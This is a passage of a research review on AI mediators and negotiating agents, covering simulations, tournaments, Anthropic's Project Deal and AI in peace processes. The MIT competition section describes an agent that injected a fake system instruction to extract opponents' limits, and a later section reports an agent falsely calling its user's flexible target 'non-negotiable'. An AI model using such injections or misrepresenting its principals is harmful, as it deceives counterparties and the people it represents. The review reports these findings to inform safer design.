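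When the researchers told the parties to compete, agreement rose by 6.8 percentage points with no mediator, 7.0 with the basic one and 10.7 with the social one. When they told the parties to avoid conflict, agreement rose by 17.5 points with no mediator but only 13.3 with the social one. A mediator can apparently do harm by interrupting people who are already making progress. Liu and colleagues also found no link between how skilful the AI judge rated an intervention and whether agreement rose afterwards. This is another reason to be careful with studies that ask observers to pick the better message.

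In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called AgentMediation from 330 real civil disputes in China and ran more than 14,000 mediations. When the parties had no instructions about how to behave, all of them accepted the final proposal in 82% of cases. That rate fell to 29% when one party was told to compete, and to 11% when all of them were. When every party was told to accommodate the others, the rate rose to 97%, but the parties were no more satisfied than they were without such instructions. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus.

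Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, ran a harder test, using only disputes in which talks had failed three times without a mediator and hiding the parties' priorities from the mediator. They measured how much of the remaining disagreement a mediator removed. For example, if the parties would score 0.4 out of 1 for agreement on their own and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has closed a third of the gap to full agreement. The best of eight models, GPT-5.4 mini, closed 34% of the gap on average. All eight together averaged 41% in disputes over purchases and other transactions, 22% in international disputes and 17% in disputes inside an organisation. Every model did worse when the parties were competitive or when both were quick to anger. The OpenAI and Google models were small, cheap versions, so the results probably understate what the strongest models can do.

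Simulations let researchers replay the same dispute with and without a mediator and change one thing at a time, but they are weaker evidence than experiments with people. A simulated party loses nothing by agreeing and answers to no one outside the talks. Its stubbornness comes largely from its instructions, so the finding that competitive parties settle less often partly reflects what the researchers told them to do. One model may also play several roles, and it may respond unusually well to text like its own. In SoCRATES, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the disputants, scored the results and served as one of the mediators.

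All three groups checked parts of their simulations against human judgment. In SoCRATES, experts' ratings of agreement correlated strongly with the automatic scores (0.82). For AgentMediation, the real mediations were confidential, so legal experts wrote reconstructions of 20 cases. Lawyers who compared these with the simulated versions usually found the two equally good. Such checks show that the conversations look plausible and the scoring is reasonable, but not that real people would have made the same concessions.

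When two people play the jersey dispute without a mediator, about one dispute in five fails. With GPT-4o as the buyer, more than half failed. Hale and Gratch chose an AI buyer partly to produce disputes that needed a mediator, but a mediator's success with that buyer may be a poor guide to its success with two people.

### Value, fairness and durability

| Study | Participants | Stakes | Comparison | Outcome | AI model |
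|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale and Gratch | 164 human sellers, AI buyer | Bonus up to $3 | AI, novice or no mediator | More seller points than with novices when integrative potential was high; no clear effect on walkouts | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini |
| Hale and colleagues, recorded disputes | 106 observers | None in the dispute | GPT-4 or novice message | Observers preferred GPT-4 by 71 to 35 | GPT-4 |
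| Hale and colleagues, live disputes | 294 people, including mediators | Bonus up to $3 | Novices more or less like the AI | Fewer failures when more alike | GPT-4o, not in the chat |
| Bergen and Kraus | 38 students, then 22 | No real dispute | AI or professional mediator, then revised AI | Similar trust; more flattery, later reduced | GPT-4o |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated | None | Two AI mediators or none | Helped competitive parties, hindered conflict-avoiding ones | GPT-4.1 in the main test |
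| Chen and colleagues | Simulated | None | Parties' behaviour varied | 82% success, 11% if all compete | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Yun and colleagues | Simulated | None | Eight AI mediators or none | Best closed 34% of the gap | GPT-5.4 mini was best |

Almost all the evidence on value created comes from one experiment with an AI buyer. It suggests that a current model can spot a trade that an untrained person misses, at least when the model knows what both sides want. No one knows whether it would beat a professional, because the only test against professionals ended before bargaining began. The AI mediators also had far better information than a mediator for hostile states could expect. No one has yet tested a live AI mediator with two human parties who have a reason to hide their priorities.

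None of these studies measured whether the split was fair. A higher total can hide a bad result for one side. If a mediator raises the seller from 30 points to 70 and lowers the buyer from 50 to 30, the total still rises from 80 to 100. The live disputes between people included a question about whether the process felt fair, but a party can feel well treated and still get the worse deal. Small terms can also favor one side without affecting the score. In both AI proposals that Hale and Gratch print as examples, a buyer who returns the jersey for a full refund must pay for return shipping, which the points did not include. Two messages do not establish a bias, but rivals vetting a mediator would want to count such terms across many disputes, and to swap the parties' roles to see whether the same side keeps paying.

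Nobody measured durability either. The volunteers had no real refund to pay or review to take down, so they could not break their agreements. The nearest substitute is in AgentMediation, where an AI judge estimated the risk that each dispute would go to court. Its estimates agreed fairly well with those of legal experts, but neither the judge nor the experts could check what happened next. An online marketplace could measure durability by offering AI mediation to a random sample of customers with real complaints, then recording a few months later whether the refund had arrived, whether the review had been taken down, and whether either side had reopened the case.

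## Tests of AI agents that bargain for each side

Instead of sharing a mediator, rival parties could each send their own AI delegate. The delegates would exchange offers directly or through a neutral platform that only carries messages and enforces deadlines. In the border dispute, State A could build its delegate at home and tell it about the eight months without any machine outside the country holding that figure. The two states would need to vet only the platform together. But each would depend on how well its delegate bargains, and one delegate may be better than the other.

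### The parts of an automated negotiator

Researchers were building negotiating programs long before language models could haggle in ordinary English. Such a program typically has four parts.

The first is a record of the preferences of its principal, the party it represents. This is usually a utility function, a formula that scores every possible deal. Suppose State A's delegate puts 70% weight on inspection visits and 30% on time, and State B's delegate does the reverse. A deal of m months and v visits is then worth 0.3 × (m − 8)/4 + 0.7 × (v − 10)/10 to A, and 0.7 × (12 − m)/4 + 0.3 × (20 − v)/10 to B.

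| Package | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months, 20 visits | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 months, 15 visits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 months, 16 visits | 0.72 | 0.12 |

The second part estimates the opponent's utility function, which the delegate cannot see. If State B keeps offering more visits but never moves from eight months, A's delegate can infer that B cares more about speed.

The third part makes offers. It commonly sets a target score that starts high and falls as the deadline approaches. Once A's target has dropped to 0.70, the first and last packages in the table both meet it. They are worth almost the same to A, but a delegate with a good model of B will offer eight months and twenty visits, because that package gives B 0.70 and the other gives B only 0.12.

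The last part determines when the delegate accepts an offer. One simple rule is to accept any offer at least as good as the one it was about to make.

A language model can do all four jobs in one conversation, but it may not respect its principal's limits. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The buyer's agent bargained the price down from $1,000 and then agreed to pay $900. Ordinary code that blocks any offer beyond a fixed limit would prevent this mistake. The tournament in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) gave language models their exact limits and put them through the same legality checks as every other kind of negotiator.

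### Fifteen years of tournaments

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has compared negotiating programs every year since 2010. It began with seven participants, and *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 850 over the first 16 editions. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a typical entry, which competed against dozens of other agents in 2022. The agents traded bids on several issues at once, and the organisers looked at both how each agent did and the two sides' combined score.

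In one league of the 2025 ANAC competition, each agent ran a simulated factory, buying materials and selling goods. For the second year in a row, the winners used rules of thumb suited to that market instead of elaborate models of their opponents. One winner focused on avoiding losses, and another tried to share the gains roughly equally to close deals quickly. ANAC also publishes every agent's code. A party could check this kind of agent far more easily than a language model, but a program that bargains over price, quantity and delivery dates could not handle a promise to withdraw "if inspections prove adequate".

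The challenge for 2026 was to mislead the opponent. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) gives the example of two people dividing fruit. Anna pretends to share Bart's love of bananas, then gives them up in return for the cherries and apples she prefers. State A could use the same trick when bargaining over time and inspection visits.

An agent's score was its gain from the deal, as a share of the most it could have gained, plus a share of one extra point. The two agents split that point in proportion to how accurately each had estimated the other's priorities. If agent A's estimate of B scored 0.9 for accuracy and B's estimate of A scored 0.6, A received 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6 of the point, and B received 0.4. Hiding its own priorities therefore raised an agent's score even when doing so didn't improve the deal. An agent that is good at this would be a difficult client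 for a shared mediator, because it could hide its priorities from the mediator in the same way.

The competition has also begun to involve people. In a pilot at the 2025 event, researchers negotiated against agents 1,456 times. ANAC's *HAN* (2026) reports that the first full human-agent league, in 2026, gave separate prizes for the agent's own gains and for people's opinions of it. In 2027, a new league will have a person and an agent negotiate as a team against a third party (ANAC, 2026).

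### Warm and ruthless agents

In February 2025, researchers at MIT ran a competition for negotiating agents built on language models. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for the agents, which then carried out 180,098 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same model, so the competition compared their instructions. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Only the price mattered in the chair sale, while in the other two the parties could trade one issue for another.

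The researchers measured how much value each agent claimed for itself, how much the two created, what impression the agent left on its counterpart and how many turns the negotiation took. They also had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own interests.

Across all the negotiations, including those that failed, warmer agents gained more for themselves, created more joint value and left a better impression. They did so by reaching more deals. In talks that ended in agreement, warmer agents earned fewer points and more dominant agents earned more. For example, if a warm agent reached a deal in 80% of its negotiations, averaging 50 points per deal, and a tough one reached a deal in 60%, averaging 60, the warm agent would earn an average of 40 points per negotiation and the tough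 one 36.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release on the study, describes some of the entries. The designer of "The Art of the Deal" told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, and other agents often walked away. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then use everything it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well on value claimed, value created and the impression it left. The overall winner, "NegoMate", reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations. Before each one, it worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point, and it hid this reasoning from its opponent.

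The link between warmth and success is only a correlation, because the designers chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The impressions also came from AI agents, though their ratings matched people's fairly well in a separate check (a correlation of 0.58). An agent's warmth may matter less between hostile parties of unequal strength. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side treats it.

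The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponent a message disguised as a system instruction. The message asked the opponent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. Many models are trained to follow instructions, and some agents complied. Whenever an opponent then proposed worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents' ratings of the experience were in the lowest 4% of the competition.

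For rival parties, this weakens one of the main attractions of separate delegates. State B may keep its twelve-month figure on its own computers, but its delegate could still be talked into revealing it. B could reduce the risk by withholding the figure from the delegate, giving it a less generous limit, and making it ask for permission before going further. The platform could also restrict delegates to filling in numbers on a form, but then they couldn't explain an offer or suggest a new issue.

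### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language-model agents can work out what the other side wants and still fail to get better deals. A skilled delegate for State A who realised that State B cares about speed would offer a faster withdrawal in exchange for more visits. The agents in the study often moved towards what their partner wanted without getting much in return. When one agent knew more about its partner than the partner knew about it, the better-informed agent tended to get less back for its concessions. A mediator might use the same knowledge better, since it doesn't have to defend one side's interests over many turns.

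Some agents also give away too much by settling quickly. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models against simulated opponents that treated every model alike in the early rounds, so the differences in results came from the models. When the models were selling and made the first offer, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Pro closed in an average of 2.1 rounds and scored 0.55 on the benchmark's measure of surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.4 rounds and GLM 5.1 averaged 5.0, and both scored at least 0.75. A government that chose its delegate by how fast or how often each candidate reached agreement could easily pick one that concedes too much.

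Delegates can also misrepresent their own principals. According to *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents bargain more aggressively in most settings when their user is present, making smaller concessions and more often presenting a flexible wish as a fixed demand. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Presenting wishes as demands had almost no correlation with how much the agent earned (0.08, compared with 0.39 for a more extreme opening offer). It could do real damage in mediation, because if B's delegate reported a preference for seven months as a fixed limit, the mediator would conclude that no deal with A was possible.

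### When one side has the stronger model

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had language models buy and sell consumer goods in deals where every dollar one side gained, the other lost. The models differed widely in bargaining strength. GPT-3.5, the weakest, did badly as a buyer and as a seller, and the choice of the seller's model affected the results more than the buyer's. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with the weaker agent paid about 2% more than they would have if the two agents had been equally strong.

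In December 2025, the AI developer Anthropic ran a similar test with real belongings, described in its *Project Deal* (2026). Each of 69 employees had a budget of $100 and told Claude, the company's AI model, in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. Their AI agents then bargained with one another for a week, and nobody could step in or approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had, but people were broadly satisfied.

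Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and participants did not know which market was real until they had filled in a survey.

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, or about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. The same broken folding bike, offered by the same seller to the same buyer, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The agents chose which deals to make, so some of Opus's advantage may have come from finding better opportunities rather than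 bargaining harder.

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results, 17 put the Opus market higher and 11 put the Haiku market higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, but 28 people are too few to rule out that many did. The survey showed these participants the results of all four markets, which gave them a better chance to notice than someone who sees only one result.

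The same could happen to a government. Suppose A's stronger delegate gets B to accept eleven and a half months and eighteen visits. Both terms are within B's limits, so B's government might be pleased with the deal and never learn that a better delegate would have got a much faster withdrawal. B could test for this before serious talks by having its delegate and a stand-in for A's negotiate many practice disputes, swapping sides, and then comparing the results.

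Better instructions may not make up for a weaker model. Some of Anthropic's employees asked their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on whether their items sold or on the prices they got or paid. Instructions mattered a good deal in the MIT competition, but everyone used the same model and many designers worked hard on their instructions. Anthropic's market was small and friendly. Companies or states with much more at stake would have stronger reasons to exploit a weaker agent, and their models could differ more than Opus and Haiku do.

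### Mediator.ai and the search for a fair package

A different kind of system learns both sides' preferences and looks for a package that is fair to both. The developer of one such service, Mediator.ai, announced it on the technology forum Hacker News in April 2026. The post, *Show HN* (sanity, 2026), traced the idea to a prenuptial agreement eight years earlier. The couple's mediator had been useful but had no systematic way to produce a final text. Nash's formula, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, seemed to provide a way. But it needs a utility function for each party, and even experts struggle to write one for a complicated agreement.

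The developer's solution depends on the observation that language models are poor at putting a number on a draft but good at saying which of two drafts someone would prefer. The service works roughly like this:

1. A language model interviews each party about what it wants, including wishes that the party may not have stated at first.
2. The system produces draft agreements, and the model compares them from each party's point of view.
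3. The system uses these comparisons to estimate how much each draft is worth to each party.
4. A genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on evolution, keeps the better drafts, combines and alters them, and repeats the process.
5. The parties see the best draft, and either can reject it.

*A Mediation Mechanism for Automated Negotiating Agents Whose Utility Changes over Time* had already proposed a mediator that uses a genetic algorithm to look for packages that cannot be improved for one side without hurting another. Mediator.ai uses the same search method but replaces the hand-written utility function with a language model.

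The developer has explained how the service is meant to work, but there appears to be no published test of whether it produces fairer agreements or ones that last. In a basic trial, pairs of people in real disputes would rank a set of drafts, and researchers would check whether the system's estimates gave the same order. The researchers could then see whether the pairs preferred the system's final draft to one from a human mediator, or to one that a language model wrote in a single attempt.

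Even accurate comparisons of which draft a party prefers may not be enough for Nash's formula, which depends on how much each party gains. Almost everyone would prefer $101 to $100, so a model can predict a preference with high confidence even when the difference hardly matters to the party. One remedy is to ask about risk, for example whether a party would take this draft or a coin toss between a better draft and no deal. The system also has to estimate what each party would get without a deal. As in the earlier example of Nash's formula, a party can gain by exaggerating that alternative, and a private interview does not remove the incentive.

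"Fair" here means the split given by Nash's formula, which depends on what each party could get without a deal. If two people who value money equally are dividing $100 and neither has an alternative, the formula gives them $50 each. If one of them could get $40 elsewhere, that person receives $70 and the other $30. A shared mediator that uses the formula can make up for a difference in bargaining skill, but the party with the better alternative still gets the better deal.

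### Separate delegates, a shared mediator or both

With separate delegates, the parties don't have to trust one machine. Each side can build, test and replace its own, and a flaw in one delegate mostly harms the side that uses it. But the Anthropic experiment suggests that the side with the better model is likely to get better terms. Separate delegates also have to find trades while hiding their priorities from each other, and two that bargain hard may fail to find any.

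A shared mediator can use both sides' priorities to propose the package of eight months and twenty visits directly. It also gives both sides the same model. However, one leak could expose both states' secrets, and one hidden bias could affect every proposal. The benefit of pooling secrets is also limited because the parties may lie to the mediator. In simple bargaining over a price, sealed bids can in theory do as well as any mediator.

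Forethought's sketch combines the two by having delegates talk through a neutral mediator. Each delegate checks with its principal when it is unsure about something important, and returns with a proposal and an explanation of what it would take to get more. The mediator's developers train it to find fair deals, while each delegate's developers train it to get good results for its side. Forethought notes that nobody yet knows how to make a delegate reliably serve its principal's real interests instead of saying what the principal wants to hear.

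The hybrid does not remove the problem of unequal models either. A stronger delegate will probably be better at finding lies that the mediator will accept as true. The parties could agree to use the same model for both delegates, as everyone did in Anthropic's all-Opus markets. But if one side had developed that model, the other would have to trust its rival's model with its secrets, and the parties would have to vet the delegates together as well as the mediator.

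Rival parties could also agree on limits for the AI agents that bargain for them. *AI Mediators* (2026), a position paper, argues that the design of AI agents should itself be subject to mediation, so that they serve society's welfare as well as their owners. Two states might each prefer to send a ruthless agent if the other sends a mild one, but both would lose if two ruthless agents failed to reach a deal. The states could promise in advance to send milder agents, but each would need a way to check that the other had kept its promise.

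A simpler safeguard is a rule that a clever delegate cannot exploit, such as a posted price that each side can only accept or refuse. But that rule works best when the sides are bargaining over a single number. In a negotiation over many issues, where an AI mediator would be most useful, a stronger delegate would have more room to gain an advantage.

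## Uses in peace processes, diplomacy and commercial disputes

Peacebuilders, diplomats and commercial arbitrators already use AI in real disputes, but they give it more limited jobs than it had in the bargaining experiments. Most often, it sorts a large group's opinions and drafts statements from them. No two governments are known to have told one AI system the worst terms they would accept and asked it to find a deal.

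### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The best-documented project ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders looked for positions they could share. The researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society groups. Diplomats call unofficial contact of this kind "track 2". It can continue when formal talks between governments, known as "track 1", have stopped.

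Many people in the field doubted that the two sides would find much common ground or could hold a useful joint dialogue. Each side also needed to know that the other could not rig the results.

The organisers divided the participants into three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either of the others. Each group held its own dialogue before all three met online. The first group would have no encouraging results from the others to build its trust. The organisers therefore asked Israeli Jews to start, because they were on the more powerful side. About 100 people took part in the separate dialogues and about 120 in the joint one.

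Each dialogue followed the same steps:

1. The organisers drafted questions, and representatives of all sides revised them until everyone found them acceptable.
2. Participants answered anonymously on Remesh, a commercial platform, and voted on a sample of one another's answers. Software estimated how they would have voted on the rest.
3. A ranking method picked out the answers most likely to have support across the group's internal divisions or, in the joint dialogue, on every side.
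4. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series listed the distinct ideas in those answers and wrote a clear version of each, keeping the participants' own words where it could.
5. Language experts compared the new statements with the originals, and a panel with members from all sides approved the final list.
6. Participants voted on every statement and ranked them. This count used no AI.

In the separate dialogues, each group described its red lines, meaning what it would refuse to do and what it would not accept from the other side. The red lines of Israeli Jews and of Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza were fairly compatible. For example, the Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and the Israelis said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians.

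One of the Israeli group's red lines was that it would not accept any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023, and some people worried that this would prevent the joint dialogue from discussing why the attack happened. The language model had written the statement, but a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders had to work out what it would permit. They resolved the problem by distinguishing a justification, which claims that the attack was morally right, from an explanation of its causes.

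### Scoring a statement by its weakest support

The third step used bridging-based ranking, which ranks statements by how well people on every side of a divide support them. The simplest version is the max-min rule. It finds the share of each group that agrees with a statement and takes the lowest share as the score. If a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s, then:

score(s) = the smallest a(s, G) among all the groups

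| Statement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Max-min score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 85% | 40% | 72% | 40 |
| Second | 70% | 72% | 68% | 70% | 68 |

An average would put the first statement slightly ahead, although most of Group 3 rejects it. The max-min rule puts the second well ahead. It also gives a large group no more influence than a small one, unlike the Habermas Machine's voting rule. This mattered because the organisers expected unequal numbers from the three sides and did not want to turn anyone away.

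The score depends on how the organisers draw the groups. If Groups 2 and 3 were the same size and the organisers merged them, 62.5% of the merged group would support the first statement, which would raise its score from 40 to 62.5. Rival parties would therefore have to agree on the groups before anyone voted.

Using too many groups causes a different problem. If the organisers also split people by age, gender and religion, the software could underestimate support in one small subgroup and so discard a statement that most people on all sides accept. Konya and colleagues reduced this risk by adding a second method, adapted from Community Notes, the feature that lets users of the social network X add context to posts. It estimates a person's vote on a statement as:

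vote ≈ μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ · fₛ

Here μ is how readily people agree with statements in general, iₚ is how readily this person does, and iₛ is the statement's appeal regardless of side. The two f terms give the positions of the person and the statement along the main division, so their product raises the estimate when both are on the same side. A good bridging statement has a high iₛ and an fₛ close to zero.

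The researchers measured each statement's distance from an ideal point with an appeal of 2 and a slant of 0. A statement with an appeal of 1.5 and a slant of 0.1 is about 0.51 from that point, while one with the same appeal and a slant of 1 is about 1.12 from it. Statements that did well by either method went on to the language model.

Bridging-based ranking works best when many individuals on each side vote according to their own views. A faction that orders its members to reject everything can reduce every max-min score to zero. If two governments have one vote each, a statement scores 100 when both accept it and 0 otherwise, so the ranking does not show which rejected text came closest to agreement.

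### What the peacebuilders agreed on

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. At least 90% of each group supported every demand. The demand that all three groups put first was an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages.

To compare priorities, Konya and colleagues gave a statement one point for each first-place ranking, half a point for each second place, a third for each third place, and so on. They averaged the points within each group and then across the three groups, so a statement that everyone ranked first would score 1. The ceasefire demand scored 0.88, and the next highest, for an international fund to prepare a long-term solution, scored 0.33.

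In the least supportive group, support for the messages to residents ranged from 84% for ending the occupation and the expansion of settlements to 96% for both peoples' right to self-determination. The project turned the demands to world leaders into a joint letter for ALLMEP to use in its advocacy.

AI made the process much faster. Konya and colleagues say that several parties can take months to agree on a politically sensitive summary, but here the drafting step took a few hours. Each round of dialogue took a few weeks, so there was time for four rounds. Machine translation also let people join a live dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic or English, although participants could not check the translations of their own answers before others voted on them.

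The researchers call their paper a case study, not research. They had no comparison group that worked without AI, so they cannot say how much of the agreement came from the software and how much came from months of preparation by people the participants trusted.

The participants were also volunteers who already worked for peace, and they did not have to give anything up. Their agreement is weak evidence of what most Israelis or Palestinians would accept, and even weaker evidence of what the governments and armed groups fighting the war would accept. The statements could be vague here too, so Konya and colleagues suggest scoring them for concreteness as well as support.

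They also chose not to publish each side's figures, because someone might use them to stir up division. This was a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders cannot see which group was least willing to support a statement.

### From peacebuilders to the public

ALLMEP continued the work with Remesh under the name AI Pulse. About 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders took part in an online dialogue and a follow-up poll in June 2025, according to ALLMEP's *AI Pulse*. They discussed how they could help end the war and advance a two-state solution, and what they needed from other countries. The results were meant for a meeting in Paris and a United Nations summit in New York.

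Between February and September 2025, ALLMEP also published studies of public opinion, mostly in Israel. The September study, which covered Israelis, Palestinians and Americans, found much more support for a regional agreement that includes a Palestinian state than for annexation or a prolonged conflict. ALLMEP and Remesh also planned to create the first online survey panel in Palestine, according to Paris Peace Forum's *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025). Konya and colleagues had said that the lack of such a panel made it harder to find representative participants.

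These studies reach people who are not peacebuilders, but they are closer to polling than to mediation. ALLMEP still describes dialogue between the two publics as an aspiration. It reports that the project's early findings informed more than 170 local organisations and advocacy in the United States and Europe. There is no public evidence that the findings led a government to change its position.

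Polls could help a mediator judge what a government can persuade its voters to accept, but publishing them could weaken that government's bargaining position. In the border dispute, a published poll showing that State B's voters would accept a year's delay would give State A a reason to hold out for all twelve months.

### The United Nations' digital dialogues

The United Nations began using Remesh in peace processes before chatbots based on large language models became popular. In June 2020, the office of its envoy for Yemen (OSESGY) consulted more than 500 Yemenis in three hours of live discussion over two days. OSESGY's *UN Special Envoy’s office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (2020) lists the topics as a nationwide ceasefire, the political process, and measures to relieve suffering. The envoy, Martin Griffiths, acknowledged that such consultations have limited reach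 and do not represent everyone. He still valued hearing from people outside the office's usual circles, and said the office would keep consulting Yemenis to inform its proposals (OSESGY's own account of the project).

Between 2020 and 2022, the UN's mission in Libya held larger dialogues, first inviting the general public and later focusing on young people (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025, *Leveraging AI in peace processes*). Participants called for an end to foreign intervention and for unified national institutions. The mission published the results, partly to put pressure on the negotiators. Stephanie Williams, then the UN's special adviser on Libya, took them to the negotiating parties and reported them to the Security Council. Nobody has shown that the negotiators decided anything differently as a result.

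Konya and colleagues report that the UN had run more than 60 of these dialogues by 2025, and that the locations also included Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti, Bolivia and Bahrain. The Finnish peace organisation CMI (2026) adds Afghanistan and Guatemala.

In all these cases the UN was the mediator, and it used AI to help sort and summarize opinions. The warring parties did not have to trust the software with their secrets, but they had an interest in how it sorted the opinions, because a biased summary could make one side's demands look more popular than they were.

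Remesh belongs to a private company. Its partnership with the UN made the technology cheaper, but Wählisch and Kufus warn that such arrangements limit how far peace organisations can adapt a tool. They mention Polis, an open-source system that groups people by opinion, as an alternative. Anyone can inspect its code, but an organisation still needs experts to run it, write good questions and interpret the results.

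CMI has also used open-source software in Yemen. Participants sent voice messages over WhatsApp, which is easier for many people than typing, and a program called Talk to the City analysed the messages with a language model. CMI (2025) reports that its AI-supported consultation of young Yemenis got around physical security barriers and gave mediators useful information about obstacles to peace.

Wählisch and Kufus have both worked for the UN and advise CMI, so they know these projects well but are not outside evaluators. They describe several ways a digital dialogue can mislead a mediator or harm participants.

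Unequal access is one danger. At the end of 2020, about two-thirds of people in Colombian cities had steady internet access, compared with less than a quarter in the countryside. An online consultation there could easily have drawn far more answers from the cities, even if the software treated every answer fairly. Surveillance is another danger. In Myanmar, cyber units linked to the military infiltrated activists' online forums and used participants' data to retaliate against them. Wählisch and Kufus say they collected only general demographic details in their own dialogues and did not store phone numbers or internet addresses.

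A model may also give each side a different account of the same event. Wählisch and Kufus cite research by Steinert and Kazenwadel in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, gave casualty figures for Israeli airstrikes that were 34% lower on average in Hebrew than in Arabic. A shared mediator that did this could widen the disagreement it was meant to settle, and the delegations might not notice. The parties could test for this by asking the same factual questions in both languages and comparing the answers. The UN has helped build a collection of texts in Yemeni, Sudanese, Iraqi and Libyan Arabic so that AI systems can handle those dialects better.

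Leaders can also hold a consultation purely for show, citing it as proof that they listened and then ignoring the results. Wählisch and Kufus therefore want formal links between digital dialogues and decision-makers. In a peace process, the parties could agree beforehand to answer the main findings in writing, which would at least let the public see which ones they rejected and why.

### Diplomats who use AI for their own side

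Governments can use AI to prepare for talks without their opponents' approval. The Russian presidential envoy Kirill Dmitriev described doing this on 27 November 2026, according to the Russian business news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ) in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026). He explained that a negotiator can ask an AI system what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then how to make it better reflect Russia's position, with stronger arguments. He said Russian models could help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough", but that people must always check the output.

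Prime presented his remarks as about diplomatic agreements in general. *Представитель Путина признался, что привлекает ИИ к работе над мирными соглашениями* (Фургалец, 2026), an article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, linked them to the talks on ending the war in Ukraine. Delegations from Russia, Ukraine, the United States and the European Union had met in Abu Dhabi earlier that month.

Dmitriev did not name the model he uses. He had recently described conversations with Grok, an American model, according to АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026). The choice of model matters for security because a negotiator who enters a draft treaty into a foreign company's chatbot may be showing it to that company and possibly to its government.

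The system Dmitriev described advises one side. It is supposed to favour Russia, so Ukraine would have no reason to trust its drafts. The drafts could still be useful to both sides if the model found terms that met a Russian concern and required only small concessions from Ukraine. They could also make things worse, since a model asked only for stronger arguments may help a government defend its demands more skilfully without bringing it closer to a deal. Mathen and Sharma (2025) warn in *Re-Programming Peace* that powerful actors may use AI tools to advance their own interests, and that unequal access to the technology could undermine trust in a peace process.

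At Harvard, a project formerly called Move37 studies how diplomats could use AI more systematically. The Belfer Center's *Computational Statecraft* describes a plan to combine language models with numerical simulators and agent-based models, which are programs that represent many actors and their responses to one another. For example, a language model could turn a draft ceasefire into a set of rules, and a simulator could then model how armed groups might react to them. The project works with diplomats and is developing guidelines for institutions. It aims to support human negotiators. It is still research and has no known use as a mediator between governments.

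### Commercial disputes

Companies are better placed than governments to try a shared AI system. They can agree to a procedure in their contract before any dispute arises, and courts will usually enforce the result, if necessary by ordering the losing company to pay. This removes much of the commitment problem that makes peace agreements fragile.

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The system first handled construction disputes decided from documents, without a hearing. It analyses the claims and evidence and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and can change it before issuing the decision.

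This goes further than mediation. The human arbitrator remains an important protection for the parties, but only if that person examines the case independently and does not simply approve a well-written draft. Consent by contract may also mean less than it seems, because a large building firm could put the clause in its standard terms, and a small subcontractor that needs the work might sign without knowing anything about the system.

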